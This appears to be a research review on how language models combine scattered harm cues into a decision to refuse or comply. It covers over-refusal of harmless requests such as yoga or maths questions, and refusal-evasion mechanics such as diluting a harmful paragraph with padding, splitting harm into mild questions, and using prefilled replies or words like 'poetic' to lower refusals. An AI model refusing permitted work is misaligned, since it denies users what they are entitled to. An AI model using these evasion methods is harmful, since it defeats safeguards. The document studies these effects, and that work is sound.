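# How language models combine scattered signs of harm into one decision to refuse or comply

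## The question and the rules a model might follow

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one small piece at a time. Companies that turn such a model into a chat assistant also train it to *refuse* (turn down) requests that would help someone do harm, rather than *comply* with them (carry them out). In this safety training, they show the model such requests with a refusal as the right answer, and reward the refusals it produces itself.

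Many harmful requests can't be recognized from a single sentence. A user can paste in forty pages of correspondence with one paragraph of bomb-making instructions in the middle and ask for a summary. Another can ask ten separate questions, each suitable for a school chemistry class, whose answers together explain how to make something dangerous. Harmless questions can also contain alarming words, as when a programmer asks how to kill a process. In each case, the model has to reach one decision from many pieces of text.

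Here a *harm cue* is any word, sentence, passage or conversation turn that counts as evidence that a request is harmful, and a *pooling rule* is how a model combines many cues into one score. The three obvious candidates are to take the strongest cue's score, average over the whole text, or keep a running total.

The rule a model follows affects which requests it gets wrong. If it judges by the strongest cue, nobody can hide a harmful paragraph by adding harmless text around it, but harm split into mild pieces gets through. If it averages the cues, padding works. If it adds them up, it resists both tricks, but it will also refuse to proofread a crime novel or a toxicology textbook, because these contain hundreds of mildly alarming sentences.

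### From text to the first word of the reply

A model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. For each token it holds a long list of numbers, the token's *activations*, and it revises that list in a series of layers. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, give the standard description of one layer. Writing $x_i$ for the activations at position $i$,

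$$\tilde{x}_i = x_i + \text{Attn}(x_1, \dots, x_i), \qquad x_i^{\text{new}} = \tilde{x}_i + \text{MLP}(\tilde{x}_i).$$

The first step is *attention*, which adds to each position a blend of information from that position and the earlier ones. The second is the *MLP* (multilayer perceptron), a small network that works on each position separately. Only attention moves information between positions, so if a model combines a cue on page 2 with a cue on page 30, attention has to bring them together. The MLPs can then transform the combined information.

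Information also flows only forwards. A sentence at the end of a prompt cannot change the activations of the sentences before it, so the model can weigh the whole request only at positions after the request. Chat software provides these positions by wrapping the user's text in a fixed template. The *template tokens* that end the user's turn and start the assistant's come just before the reply. The model uses the last of these tokens to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it, and runs the model again.

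In a chat model without visible reasoning, the first token of the response is already part of the answer, which begins "I cannot" or "Sure". *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) points out that such a model has no room to deliberate, so it has to choose between refusing and complying at the boundary between prompt and response.

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) measured how much those opening words affect the rest of the reply. They gave 330 harmful instructions to two safety-trained models. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and a Gemma 7B model opened with "I am unable" in 96.7%. Even the base versions of the two families, which had no safety training, mostly continued a refusal once it was started for them. When each reply began with "I apologize,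 but I cannot", the share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma.

So this kind of model has to more or less finish pooling the cues by the first output token, though nothing in the architecture prevents it from changing course partway through a reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that inserting the assistant's template tokens again in the middle of a harmful reply can still trigger a refusal. Ordinary safety training gives a model little practice at refusing partway through because, as Qi and colleagues remark, human writers do not naturally compose examples that start to help and then refuse. By contrast, models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer can collect cues in that reasoning.

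### Maximum, average and sum

Cut a prompt into $n$ pieces and let $s_i$ be the harm score of piece $i$. The three rules are

$$S_{\max} = \max_i s_i, \qquad S_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i, \qquad S_{\text{sum}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i.$$

The vocabulary of pooling comes from multiple instance learning, a branch of machine learning in which a collection of items has a label but the labels of the individual items are unknown. *A Comparison of Five Multiple Instance Learning Pooling Functions* (Wang, Li and Metze, 2018) studies one such problem, in which a ten-second recording is labeled only as containing a siren or not, and a network scores every fraction of a second. Researchers in this field usually assume that a collection is positive if and only if at least one item in it is positive, and the maximum rule implements this assumption directly.

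Even when the maximum is the right rule for a task, it can be hard to learn. When the network makes a mistake, training corrects only the top-scoring item, so the network may miss other occurrences of the siren. In a test on 17 vehicle and warning sounds, Wang and colleagues found that the network with maximum pooling located only 27.7% of the sound events, while the one with average pooling located 48.5% but raised far more false alarms.

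The sum is the rule with the strongest basis in probability theory. The *log-odds* of an outcome is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the probability of the opposite outcome, and independent pieces of evidence add on this scale. A report that is right 65% of the time adds $\ln(0.65/0.35) \approx 0.62$ to the log-odds of the outcome it supports. If the two outcomes were equally likely at the start, one report raises the probability of that outcome to 65%, three independent reports that agree raise it to 86.5%, and six raise it to 97.6%. A word-for-word copy of an earlier report adds nothing because it is not independent evidence.

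*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) tested whether four commercial models can add evidence in this way. Each problem had a hidden yes-or-no fact and two sources that made three reports each. The prompt gave every relevant probability, including how far the reports of one source depended on each other, and the model had to state the probability of the fact. At one level of dependence, three agreeing reports from a single source should count as 1.702 independent reports. Claude Opus 5.5 gave them a weight of 1.700 and GPT-6.1 Sol 1.702, while Claude Haiku 5.5 gave them 2.640 and GPT-6 Luna 0.672.

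Opus and Sol ran with reasoning switched on, and the other two models ran without it. The models also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not establish that reasoning caused the difference in results. The task was arithmetic on stated probabilities. It shows that some current models can add evidence almost perfectly when asked, but not whether they do anything similar when deciding to refuse a request.

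Unlike a maximum, a sum also depends on what counts as one item. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) kept retrieved content fixed and varied only the number of records it was divided into. Splitting the content into more records raised its weight in the models' decisions by 10 to 33 percentage points, depending on the model and setting, and merging records lowered it by 9 to 32. The same could hold for harm cues, so a threatening paragraph may get a different weight when it is split into five bullet points.

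### Where the threshold comes in

Every pooling rule produces a number, and a model needs a threshold to turn that number into a decision to refuse or comply. This is as true of the maximum rule as of a running total. A threshold is therefore not a separate rule alongside the maximum and the average, though people sometimes list it as one, usually picturing a total that rises until it triggers a refusal.

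Misuse detectors make the two steps explicit. The probes in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) first pool the signals from all tokens of a prompt into one score, using a mean, a weighted average or a maximum, and then check whether the score exceeds a cut-off $\tau$. The same division applies inside a language model, although no engineer wrote down either step. How the cues combine into a score is therefore a separate question from how sharply the decision changes with the score.

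A simple formula for the second step is the logistic curve,

$$P(\text{refuse}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(S - \tau)}},$$

where $S$ is the pooled score, $\tau$ the threshold and $k$ the sharpness. With $k = 5$, a score 0.1 above the threshold gives a 62% chance of refusal and a score 0.1 below it 38%. With $k = 50$ the chances are 99.3% and 0.7%. Any of the three pooling rules can go with any value of $k$.

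### A worked example

In this example, a strong cue scores 0.9, a weak cue 0.3 and a harmless sentence 0. The threshold is 0.5 for the maximum and the sum, but 0.15 for the average, because averages over mostly harmless text are small. For simplicity, the model always refuses above the threshold and always complies below it.

| Prompt | Maximum | Average | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One strong cue in 5 sentences | 0.9: refuse | 0.18: refuse | 0.9: refuse |
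| One strong cue in 100 sentences | 0.9: refuse | 0.009: comply | 0.9: refuse |
| Four weak cues in 5 sentences | 0.3: comply | 0.24: refuse | 1.2: refuse |

The thresholds here are invented, and other thresholds would change some of the entries, but the order of the scores within each column would stay the same. An experimenter can therefore rule out a pooling rule by comparing two prompts, even without knowing the model's threshold. The four weak cues score higher than the lone strong cue among 100 sentences under both the average and the sum (1.2 against 0.9 for the sum), so only the maximum rule could make a model refuse the long prompt and comply with the four weak cues. A model that refuses the four weak cues and complies with the long prompt cannot be following the maximum, but it might be following the average, or a sum with a threshold between 0.9 and 1.2.

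A harmless sentence need not score exactly zero on the log-odds scale, because ordinary text is slight evidence that the request is ordinary. If each harmless sentence scores −0.01 instead, the sum for the short prompt with the strong cue barely changes, to 0.86, and the sum for the four weak cues becomes 1.19. In the 100-sentence prompt, however, the 99 harmless sentences subtract 0.99, so the total falls to −0.09 and the model complies. The decisions in the sum column are now refuse, comply, refuse, the same as in the average column. Dilution by harmless text therefore does not prove that a model is averaging, because harmless text also dilutes a sum that counts it as evidence against harm.

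An experiment could still tell the two rules apart. With these numbers, the average drops to its threshold after five harmless sentences, while the total takes 40 to fall to 0.5. Making the whole prompt ten times longer, with cues and harmless text in the same proportion, leaves the average unchanged but increases the total tenfold.

In a real model, a sentence's score depends on its context, but these formulas treat it as fixed. Attention mixes the context into every token before any pooling takes place, so "kill" can mean something different after "Python". Context can also make text more harmful, as when two harmless questions are dangerous together. If each question scores zero alone, the maximum, average and sum are also zero, so a model that refuses the pair must be doing something that none of the three formulas describes.

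### Why attention is neither a mean nor a maximum

Because attention is what carries cues across the text, its own arithmetic is a natural place to look for a pooling rule. An attention *head*, one of many that work side by side in each layer, gives every token a relevance score $e_i$ and turns the scores into weights with a function called *softmax*:

$$a_i = \frac{e^{e_i/\theta}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{e_j/\theta}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i v_i,$$

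where $v_i$ is the information at token $i$ and $\theta$, the temperature, is normally fixed. The weights always add up to one. This is an *attention-weighted average*, in which higher-scoring tokens get exponentially more weight. As $\theta$ approaches zero all the weight goes to the top token and the output is that of a maximum. At a very large $\theta$ the weights even out into a plain mean.

Between those extremes, the result depends on the prompt's length. If one token scores 5 above all the others and $\theta = 1$, its weight is $e^5 \approx 148$ times that of any other token. Among 100 tokens, its share of the total weight is $148/(148+99)$, or 60%. Among 10,000 tokens, it is $148/(148+9{,}999)$, or 1.5%. The same head with the same cue therefore behaves much like a maximum in a short prompt and much like a mean in a long one. If the cue carries a harm value of 0.9 and every other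 token carries zero, the output falls from 0.54 in the shorter prompt to 0.013 in the longer one.

Several such cues split the weight, and their combined share depends only on the proportion of the text they make up. For example, 100 cues among 10,000 tokens together get 60%, the same as one cue among 100. In this respect, attention resembles the average rule rather than the sum.

*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) proved that this fading is unavoidable if relevance scores stay between fixed bounds, as they must in a standard transformer with a finite vocabulary. Every weight then shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ as the text's length $n$ grows. The paper calls a function *sharp* if its output depends on a constant number of its inputs, however many there are, as a maximum does but an average does not. The researchers also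 trained a small network with one attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. Its attention focused clearly on that item at those sizes but spread over more items as they repeatedly doubled the set size.

*Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) derives that a token keeps its share of attention only if its lead over the other tokens grows with the logarithm of the context length. In the example above, the token would need a lead of 9.6 instead of 5 to keep 60% of the attention at 10,000 tokens.

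Leads of 5 fit within the score ranges measured in real models. When Veličković and colleagues fed about 4,000 tokens of computer code to two Gemma models, the gap between the highest and lowest relevance scores in a head averaged 5.7 in the smaller model and 5.8 in the larger. With a gap of 5.7, no single token among 4,000 can get more than about 7% of the weight. But some heads had much larger gaps, up to 14.8 in the smaller model and 32.7 in the larger, and a head with a gap of 14.8 could still put more than 99% of its weight on one token at that length. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a few heads that pick out the strongest cue in any prompt of ordinary size, but it doesn't show whether safety training produces them.

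Direct measurements at greater lengths come from a task unrelated to refusal. In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to find the one relevant document among many. As the collection grew from 500 documents to 10,000, or roughly a million tokens, the relevant document's share of a key attention layer's output fell from 0.91 to 0.01 as irrelevant documents took its place. The overall size of that output shrank by only about a third. Gemini 3 Flash, which had no special training for the task, fell from finding 95.0% of the relevant documents to 16.2%.

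Multiplying the relevance scores by the logarithm of the number of documents and shortlisting documents midway through the network raised the small model's performance on the largest collection from almost zero to about 20%, matching a conventional search method. The collections were full of wrong documents chosen because they resembled the right answers. A paragraph about nerve gas would stand out more among cooking recipes, so these figures are better evidence that dilution happens than of how quickly it would affect a harm cue.

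Some of the attention weight may be unavailable from the start. In many models, certain tokens act as *attention sinks*, which receive a lot of attention but supply little information. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) notes that a sink that takes half the attention does more damage at a million tokens than at four thousand, because the remaining attention is spread over more tokens.

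A model has dozens of layers with many attention heads in each, and the MLP after every round of attention can amplify a faint signal or cut it off. So even a network built from weighted averages can act as if it takes the maximum or the total of the signs of harm. Finding out how a whole model pools these signs requires testing its behaviour.

### What an experimenter can change

The simplest way to tell these rules apart is to add harmless text to a prompt. The maximum stays the same, the average falls, and the sum stays the same, or falls if harmless text counts as evidence against harm. Very long prompts can disrupt a model for reasons unrelated to harm, so it helps to also test a version that replaces harmless text with other harmless text of the same length.

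Adding weak cues is another way to tell the rules apart. The maximum stays the same as long as a stronger cue is present, while the sum always rises. The average moves towards the new cue's score, so it can fall. For example, a prompt with one strong cue averages 0.9, and adding a weak cue scored at 0.3 lowers the average to 0.6. If a model refused less after someone added a mildly suspicious sentence, a sum would be hard to accept as the explanation.

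A third manipulation is to change the order of the pieces. All three formulas give the same score for the same pieces in any order, so if moving a harmful passage from the beginning to the end changes the outcome, the model weights positions unequally or interprets later text in light of earlier text. There is reason to expect such a change, since Liu and colleagues found that order substantially affected how four models weighed a fixed set of records.

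The results of such tests are usually averages over many prompts, which can mislead about the second question, how sharply a score becomes a decision. Suppose an experimenter adds harm cues one at a time to each of ten prompts. The model switches from always complying to always refusing at one cue on the first prompt, at two cues on the second, and so on up to ten. The average refusal rate then rises in a straight line from 10% at one cue to 100% at ten, which looks like a gradual response even though the model switched abruptly on every prompt.

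Psychologists encountered this problem long ago in learning curves. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* recounts William Estes's warning that a mean curve could arise from an infinite variety of individual curves. If people each discover a rule suddenly, but at different times, their average learning curve is smooth. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) describes a case with language models. When a model can try each problem many times, its failure rate on any one problem falls exponentially with the number of attempts. But the average failure rate across problems can follow a power law, which declines much more slowly, because a few very hard problems dominate the average.

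Averaging over prompts can also hide the pooling rule. Suppose a model strictly follows the maximum rule, and each passage that an experimenter adds has a one-in-five chance of being strong enough to trigger a refusal alone. Over many prompts, the refusal rate is 20% with one passage, 36% with two, 67% with five and 89% with ten. The rate rises as it might if the model were adding up weak cues, but only because prompts with more passages are more likely to contain one that triggers a refusal alone. To show that weak cues add up, an experimenter first has to show that the model complies when given each cue alone.

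Both problems can be solved by varying one thing in a single prompt and sampling many replies at each setting. *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (2024) did this with a question about whether a number is larger than 42. As the number increased, a Mistral model's replies changed abruptly around 42. The same method can be used to study refusal, though the change may be less abrupt because questions about harm often lack the correct answers that arithmetic has.

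### Recognising harm, refusing, and encouragement to comply

A model can recognise harm and comply anyway, or refuse a harmless request, which is called *over-refusal*. In an extreme case, Arditi and colleagues added a direction that causes refusal to a Gemma model's activations, and the model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Studies that ask a model to point out the harmful sentences in a document, or that train a detector on its activations, therefore do not measure refusal. They can help explain how cues combine, but they do not show that the same combination determines the model's reply.

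Refusal can be measured in more than one way. Arditi and colleagues count a reply as a refusal if it contains a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry", and separately have another model, Llama Guard 2, judge whether the content is safe. A reply that apologises and then explains how to pick a lock counts as a refusal because of the apology, even though the judge rates it unsafe.

Some harmful text pushes a model towards complying, so it is not a harm cue. A *demonstration* is an example exchange that a user places in the prompt before the real request, and it can have this effect if it shows an assistant answering a dangerous question. Harmful text at the start of the reply can have a similar effect. Qi and colleagues supplied the opening tokens of a harmful answer and let safety-trained models continue. As they supplied more tokens, the rate of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50%.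 If a model kept a running total of signs of harm, such text would lower it. Evidence that the effects of demonstrations add up would therefore show that encouragement to comply adds up. Whether signs of danger also add up needs separate evidence.

Some recent models also do more than choose between refusing and complying. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI had traditionally trained its models either to comply fully or to refuse outright, and why this works badly for questions with both innocent and dangerous uses. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of someone who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display, which could be for a holiday show or for a bomb. Since GPT-5, the company has trained models to be as helpful as they safely can, which may mean answering in general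 terms, and a count of refusals doesn't include such answers.

Sometimes a separate classifier makes the decision instead of the model. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that separate, smaller classifiers detected these questions, which then went to a less capable model. To the user this can look like a refusal by Fable 5, but the rule for combining signs of harm is the classifier's.

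## One alarming word in a harmless request

In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) show a fine-tuned Llama model that refused both a question about how to blow up a house and a harmless one about how to blow up a balloon. Over-refusals like the second are the simplest case of pooling, because they involve a single alarming cue in one otherwise harmless sentence.

### Ranking words by their effect on refusal

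In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) measured how single words affect refusal in eight open models of up to 27 billion parameters, five from the Qwen3.5 family and one each from Llama, Gemma and Phi. They first looked for what harm words have in common inside a model. They appended each of 24 harm words to each of 96 prompts, then made a parallel version with neutral words of matching length, such as "garden" for "bomb" or "compass" for "illegal". At the last two template tokens, they subtracted the activations of the neutral version from those of the harmful one. The average of these 2,304 differences is a direction much like a refusal direction, though researchers usually extract refusal directions from whole requests rather than single words.

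Steering showed that this direction affects behaviour. Adding 1.5 times the average difference to unmodified prompts raised the refusal rate by 4 to 39 percentage points, depending on the model, while adding random vectors of the same size changed it by at most 2 points.

With Qwen3.5-4B, the model they studied most closely, the researchers then scored 71,583 words. They appended each word $w$ to 48 harmless prompts that the model tends to refuse, and measured how far it moved the activations along the direction:

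$$\text{score}(w) = \frac{1}{48}\sum_{p=1}^{48} \frac{(h_{p+w} - h_p)\cdot\hat{\mu}}{\sigma}.$$

Here $h_p$ is the activations on prompt $p$, $h_{p+w}$ is the activations on the same prompt with the word appended, $\hat{\mu}$ is the direction scaled to length one, and $\sigma$ is the typical spread of such readings across prompts. Sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crimes ranked highest. "Bomb" and "gun" ranked a little lower, at the 97th and 98th percentiles. Words for a style of writing, such as "poetic" and "whimsical", ranked lowest.

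The researchers also tested whether high-scoring words led to refusals. They took ten of the highest-scoring words from a second ranking, made with plainer prompts, and appended each to 20 harmless prompts that Qwen3.5-4B had refused less than 1% of the time. The model then refused 26% to 58% of the time, depending on the word, which was on average 37 percentage points more than with neutral words.

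A human reader would see the same request as before with a stray word at the end, but in 98.6% of its refusals the model addressed the word as part of what the user wanted. The experiment therefore shows that one word can change the decision, but the word may do so by changing how the model interprets the request.

Adding an unrelated harm word to the end of a harmful prompt raised refusal by 10 to 49 points across all eight models. The test used 130 prompts that every model answered at least some of the time. In Qwen3.5-4B, refusal rose 37 points with the word at the start or end of the prompt, but only 21 with the word in the middle. None of the three pooling formulas accounts for the word's position.

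### Words that lower refusal

Zhang and colleagues appended ten low-scoring words to 96 harmful prompts and to 96 harmless prompts that Qwen3.5-4B tends to refuse. They compared each with a neutral word of matching length. All ten lowered refusal, by an average of 19 points on the harmful prompts and 30 on the harmless ones. Four of them show the range:

| Appended word | Change on harmful prompts (points) | Change on harmless prompts (points) |
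|---|---|---|
| poetic | −36 | −45 |
| whimsical | −32 | −46 |
| sarcastically | −17 | −69 |
| creatively | −8 | −7 |

The researchers had earlier picked 24 words by hand that they expected to reassure a model, in groups such as educational, professional and fictional terms. No group clearly lowered refusal, and words about containment raised it by 7.5 points.

The added word may again have changed the request. With "poetic" at the end, the model carried out the task in a poetic style, and a poem about a dangerous subject may be a less harmful request than instructions. So these results don't show that "poetic" counts as evidence of good intentions.

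### What a single word reveals about pooling

The maximum rule can explain how one word changes a decision, if that word is a stronger cue than anything else in the prompt. A sum can also explain it, if the total was already close to the threshold. An average is also possible because the prompts were short. The 48 used for the ranking averaged only 19 words, so one added word makes up a twentieth of such a prompt. But on the plain prompts that the model almost never refused, the sum was presumably far from its threshold, so the added word would need a high score of its own under any of the rules.

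The words that lower refusal are harder to explain with a maximum over fixed scores, since adding a word can never lower that maximum. Dilution doesn't explain the drop, because the neutral words made the prompts just as long. A sum or an average can explain it if "poetic" has a negative score.

The model could still be using a maximum if the scores depend on context. "Poetic" might lower the score of the alarming word elsewhere in the prompt, and the model could then decide by the highest remaining score. There is good evidence that context affects scores in this way. When Zhang and colleagues compared harmless and harmful prompts that share the word "kill", their direction separated the two groups almost perfectly. The ranking of the vocabulary also changed a lot with the prompts used to make it. "Bomb" fell from the 97th percentile to the 70th when the researchers used plain prompts instead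 of ones the model tends to refuse, and the two rankings correlated at only 0.32. So the word-level results rule out a maximum over fixed scores, but not a maximum over scores that the model has adjusted for context.

Another test covered the whole ranking by appending 40 words, from the lowest-scoring to the highest, to new prompts that each model refused about half the time. In Qwen3.5-4B, refusal fell by 17 points with the lowest-scoring group of words and rose by 37 with the highest, increasing at each of the seven steps between groups. The other models showed the same trend, with five to seven of the seven steps in the expected order. The drop in refusal with the lowest-scoring words is better evidence against a strict maximum than the gradual increase across groups. Under a strict maximum, refusal of a prompt would jump once the added word became its strongest cue, but that point differs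 between prompts, so the average would still rise gradually.

Zhang and colleagues changed only one word or phrase at a time, so it is unknown whether the effects of single words add up. The most direct test would be to add two words at once. Suppose a model refuses a prompt 10% of the time, and either of two words alone raises this to 25%. Each word alone triples the odds of refusal, from 1:9 to 1:3. If their effects add on the log-odds scale, using both words triples the odds again, to 1:1, and the model refuses 50% of the time. If the model takes the maximum instead, it still refuses 25% of the time. The test would hardly separate a sum from an average, because in a 20-word prompt the second word moves the average about 91% as much as the first, and in longer prompts the figure is closer to 100%.

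The study found that in Qwen3.5-4B, the tokens at the end of the prompt did not attend more to "bomb" than to "garden". They should have if the model pooled words by an attention-weighted average that favours harm cues. The MLPs contributed 73% of the shift along the direction, mostly in the later layers, and direct attention to the word contributed 1%. Attention might still have moved the information to the end of the prompt in several steps through other tokens. Three quarters of this model's layers use a different mechanism instead of ordinary attention, so the result may not hold for other models.

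### The cake that could explode with flavor

Researchers can also start from a prompt that a model refuses and ask which words caused the refusal. *EVOREFUSE* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) created such prompts with an evolutionary search. GPT-4o repeatedly rewrote requests to sound more alarming while staying harmless, and the search kept the versions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused most confidently. Llama refused 65% of the final 582 prompts, but no more than 14% of those in any of eight other over-refusal tests.

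One example is a request for a recipe for a "dangerous cake" that could "explode with flavor" at a party. To find out which words mattered, Wu and colleagues calculated how much a tiny change to each word's input would affect the model's tendency to refuse. "Dangerous" and "explode" had a strong influence, while the harmless context of cake, flavor and party had little. When the researchers replaced "dangerous" with "bold" and "explode" with "burst", the model complied, and "recipe" and "cake" became the most influential words. Across the whole collection of examples, words such as "manipulate", "exploit" and "fraud" ranked highest.

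The rewrite replaced both alarming words at once, so it doesn't show whether either alone would have triggered the refusal. Two other examples changed only one word. Llama refused a question about how to "overpower" someone with the spiciness of a dish but answered when the word was "impress", and it refused a question about how to "bomb" a school test but answered when the word was "fail". All these analyses used a system prompt that told the model to refuse unsafe instructions, which may have made refusals easier to trigger.

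Gradients also have limits of their own as evidence about pooling:

- Wu and colleagues used absolute values, so a word that strongly lowers refusal would look the same as one that raises it.
- A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, which can differ greatly from the effect of removing the word.
- In a plain sum, a small increase in any word's score raises the total equally, however large that score already is. A large gradient at "dangerous" therefore means that the model is sensitive to changes there, not that the word supplies most of the total.

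If the model took an exact maximum over fixed word scores, only the top-scoring word would have a nonzero gradient. Both alarming words stood out, which is slight evidence against such a maximum. But if "explode" also changes how the model processes "dangerous", both words could stand out even with a maximum.

In *Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs*, Pu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) added up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, which avoids relying on tiny changes. But they did this on a small classifier that they had trained to imitate each model's refusals, so the results explain the classifier's decisions rather than the model's. They also divided each word's score by how common the word is in English, which ranks common words lower regardless of their effect.

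Replacing words and counting refusals is a more direct test, and the results suggest that the rest of the prompt matters more than the cake example implies. Zhang and colleagues replaced the most alarming word in harmless prompts with a milder synonym. In Qwen3.5-4B the refusal rate fell from 93% to 65%, so in most cases the remaining text was enough for a refusal. Across the eight models the rate fell by 5 to 29 points, compared with 1 to 5 when they replaced an unimportant word. Some of the synonyms changed the meaning of the prompt. GPT-6 Luna, used as an independent judge, judged that only a third of the new prompts made the same request as the originals. Among those, the rate still fell by 5 to 19 points.

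### Why training ties refusal to particular words

How much a model relies on alarming words depends on the answers it was trained to give. Kim and Kim fine-tuned two versions of Llama-3.1-8B on 256 harmful requests. The first was trained on answers that opened with a stock refusal and then explained the reason, and the second on the explanations alone. They then removed words from harmless test prompts, measured how much this changed each model's uncertainty about the first token of its answer, and sorted the results by hand. Alarming words dominated in 48 of 79 prompts from one test for the first model and in none for the second. In 78 of those prompts, the words that mattered most to the second model's result were ones that carried the meaning of the request.

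The model trained without stock refusals also complied with 71% of the harmless prompts in that test, up from 39%. Its compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% in one test and rose from 2% to 6% in another. The way transformers combine text therefore does not by itself explain why a single word can have so much influence.

In another experiment, Kim and Kim used the stock refusal only for training requests that contained one chosen word. When the word was "shoot", compliance with harmless questions containing it fell from 88% to 72%. For "kill", it fell from 82% to 76%, a difference of three questions out of 50.

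Training can also make a model refuse requests because of harmless words. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) defines a *refusal trigger* as the harmless wording left in a harmful training example after removing whatever signals harmful intent. For example, one training request asks how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal sensitive documents from an office. Its trigger asks how to access a filing cabinet and retrieve documents legally and securely. GPT-4o wrote the triggers, and the researchers kept only those it was also willing to answer.

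They then fine-tuned an "uncensored" Llama 3 model, which had refused only 3.6% of the triggers. After training on refusals of harmful requests alone, it refused every trigger, which is unsurprising for a model trained only on refusals. When ordinary instructions with helpful answers made up 80% of the training weight, the model still refused 71.4% of the triggers. It also refused 70.6% of paraphrases that kept every detail, 64.3% of versions that could drop one detail, and 45.4% of versions that could drop any number of details.

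Adding up many weak cues would produce this decline, since each lost detail lowers the total. Taking only the strongest cue could also produce it, if each request has one decisive detail that looser versions are more likely to lose. Xue and colleagues did not test the details one by one.

For each ordinary question in a test set, they also found the 5 to 20 triggers with the most similar activations at the final token, averaged over the layers from the 15th onwards. Questions that a fine-tuned Llama 2 model refused were closer to the triggers than questions it answered. The researchers take this as evidence that similarity to triggers drives over-refusal. But the model refused almost all the triggers, and activations at the final token already reflect whether it will refuse. The refused questions may therefore resemble the triggers because the model is about to refuse both.

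Changing the training data gives stronger evidence. When the helpful examples came from a general collection of about 22,000 instructions, the fine-tuned Llama 3 model refused 57% of ordinary chat questions and 96% of grade-school maths problems. With only 248 helpful examples based on the triggers, it refused 21% of the chat questions and 1% of the maths problems. However, its compliance with harmful requests rose from 1.4% to 8.0% on one test.

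If a model refuses nearly all of the maths problems, alarming words alone may not explain how it pools signs of harm. The model either starts out close to refusing or treats ordinary wording as a sign of harm. In such a model, adding harmless text could raise the harm score instead of lowering it.

### Over-refusal in newer models

The best current models seldom refuse the harmless prompts in older tests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested six commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on ten public prompt collections in August 2026, and found the classic over-refusal tests "close to saturated". Claude Opus 5 refused 6.2% of the harder prompts in one test, OR-Bench, and a separate classifier blocked another 17.4%. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3.5-4B, a much smaller model, refused 89% of the harder OR-Bench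 prompts.

Model size alone doesn't explain such differences. Among the 25 models that Pu and colleagues tested, larger Llama models refused fewer harmless prompts, but larger Gemma and Qwen models refused more. Specialist subjects also remain difficult. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave the same biology research prompts to a range of models and found refusal rates from 0.6% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.9% for Kimi K2.6. Three models refused more than half of the prompts written as plainly legitimate research requests.

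Refusal rates alone cannot show whether newer models combine cues differently. A developer can reduce over-refusal by raising the threshold for refusal, or by training the model to give "kill" a lower harm score when it refers to a computer process. Either change would work whether the model combines cues by taking their maximum, average or sum.

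## Harmful passages in a growing amount of harmless text

A long document that a user pastes into a chat may contain a few harmful passages among many harmless ones. The harmless text should weaken the signal of harm under the average rule but not under the maximum rule. Researchers have varied the surrounding text by burying a harmful request in padding and by requesting a harmless task, such as translation, on text that contains harmful passages. They have also asked models to point out the harmful sentences in a long list, which tests recognition rather than refusal.

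### Finding harmful sentences in a long list

Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, gave three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters numbered lists of sentences and asked them to return the numbers of the harmful ones. The sentences were mostly tweets and Wikipedia comments of about 30 tokens each, and "harmful" meant toxic, offensive or hateful, depending on the dataset. The lists ran from 600 to 6,000 tokens, and harmful sentences made up 5% to 50% of them. The researchers drew 128 random lists for each setting.

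They first showed the models one sentence at a time. This table gives the *recall*, which is the percentage of harmful sentences that a model flagged:

| Model | Toxic comments | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 98.4 | 89.4 | 89.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94.5 | 77.3 | 70.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 97.5 | 84.5 | 90.0 |

The models reached these figures partly by flagging too much. Llama flagged 37.5% of the comments in the first dataset, although only 10.8% were toxic, so it flagged about 30% of the harmless ones. If it classified sentences in a long prompt the same way and followed the maximum rule, a thread of ten harmless comments would have a 97% chance of being flagged.

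The models flagged less in long lists, and Llama's recall fell below its single-sentence level on all three datasets. The paper shows the size of the drop only in charts. To isolate the effect of dilution, Ghorbanpour and Fraser kept the number of harmful sentences fixed and added harmless ones, up to a total of 200. Recall fell, and so did *precision*, the percentage of flagged sentences that are harmful.

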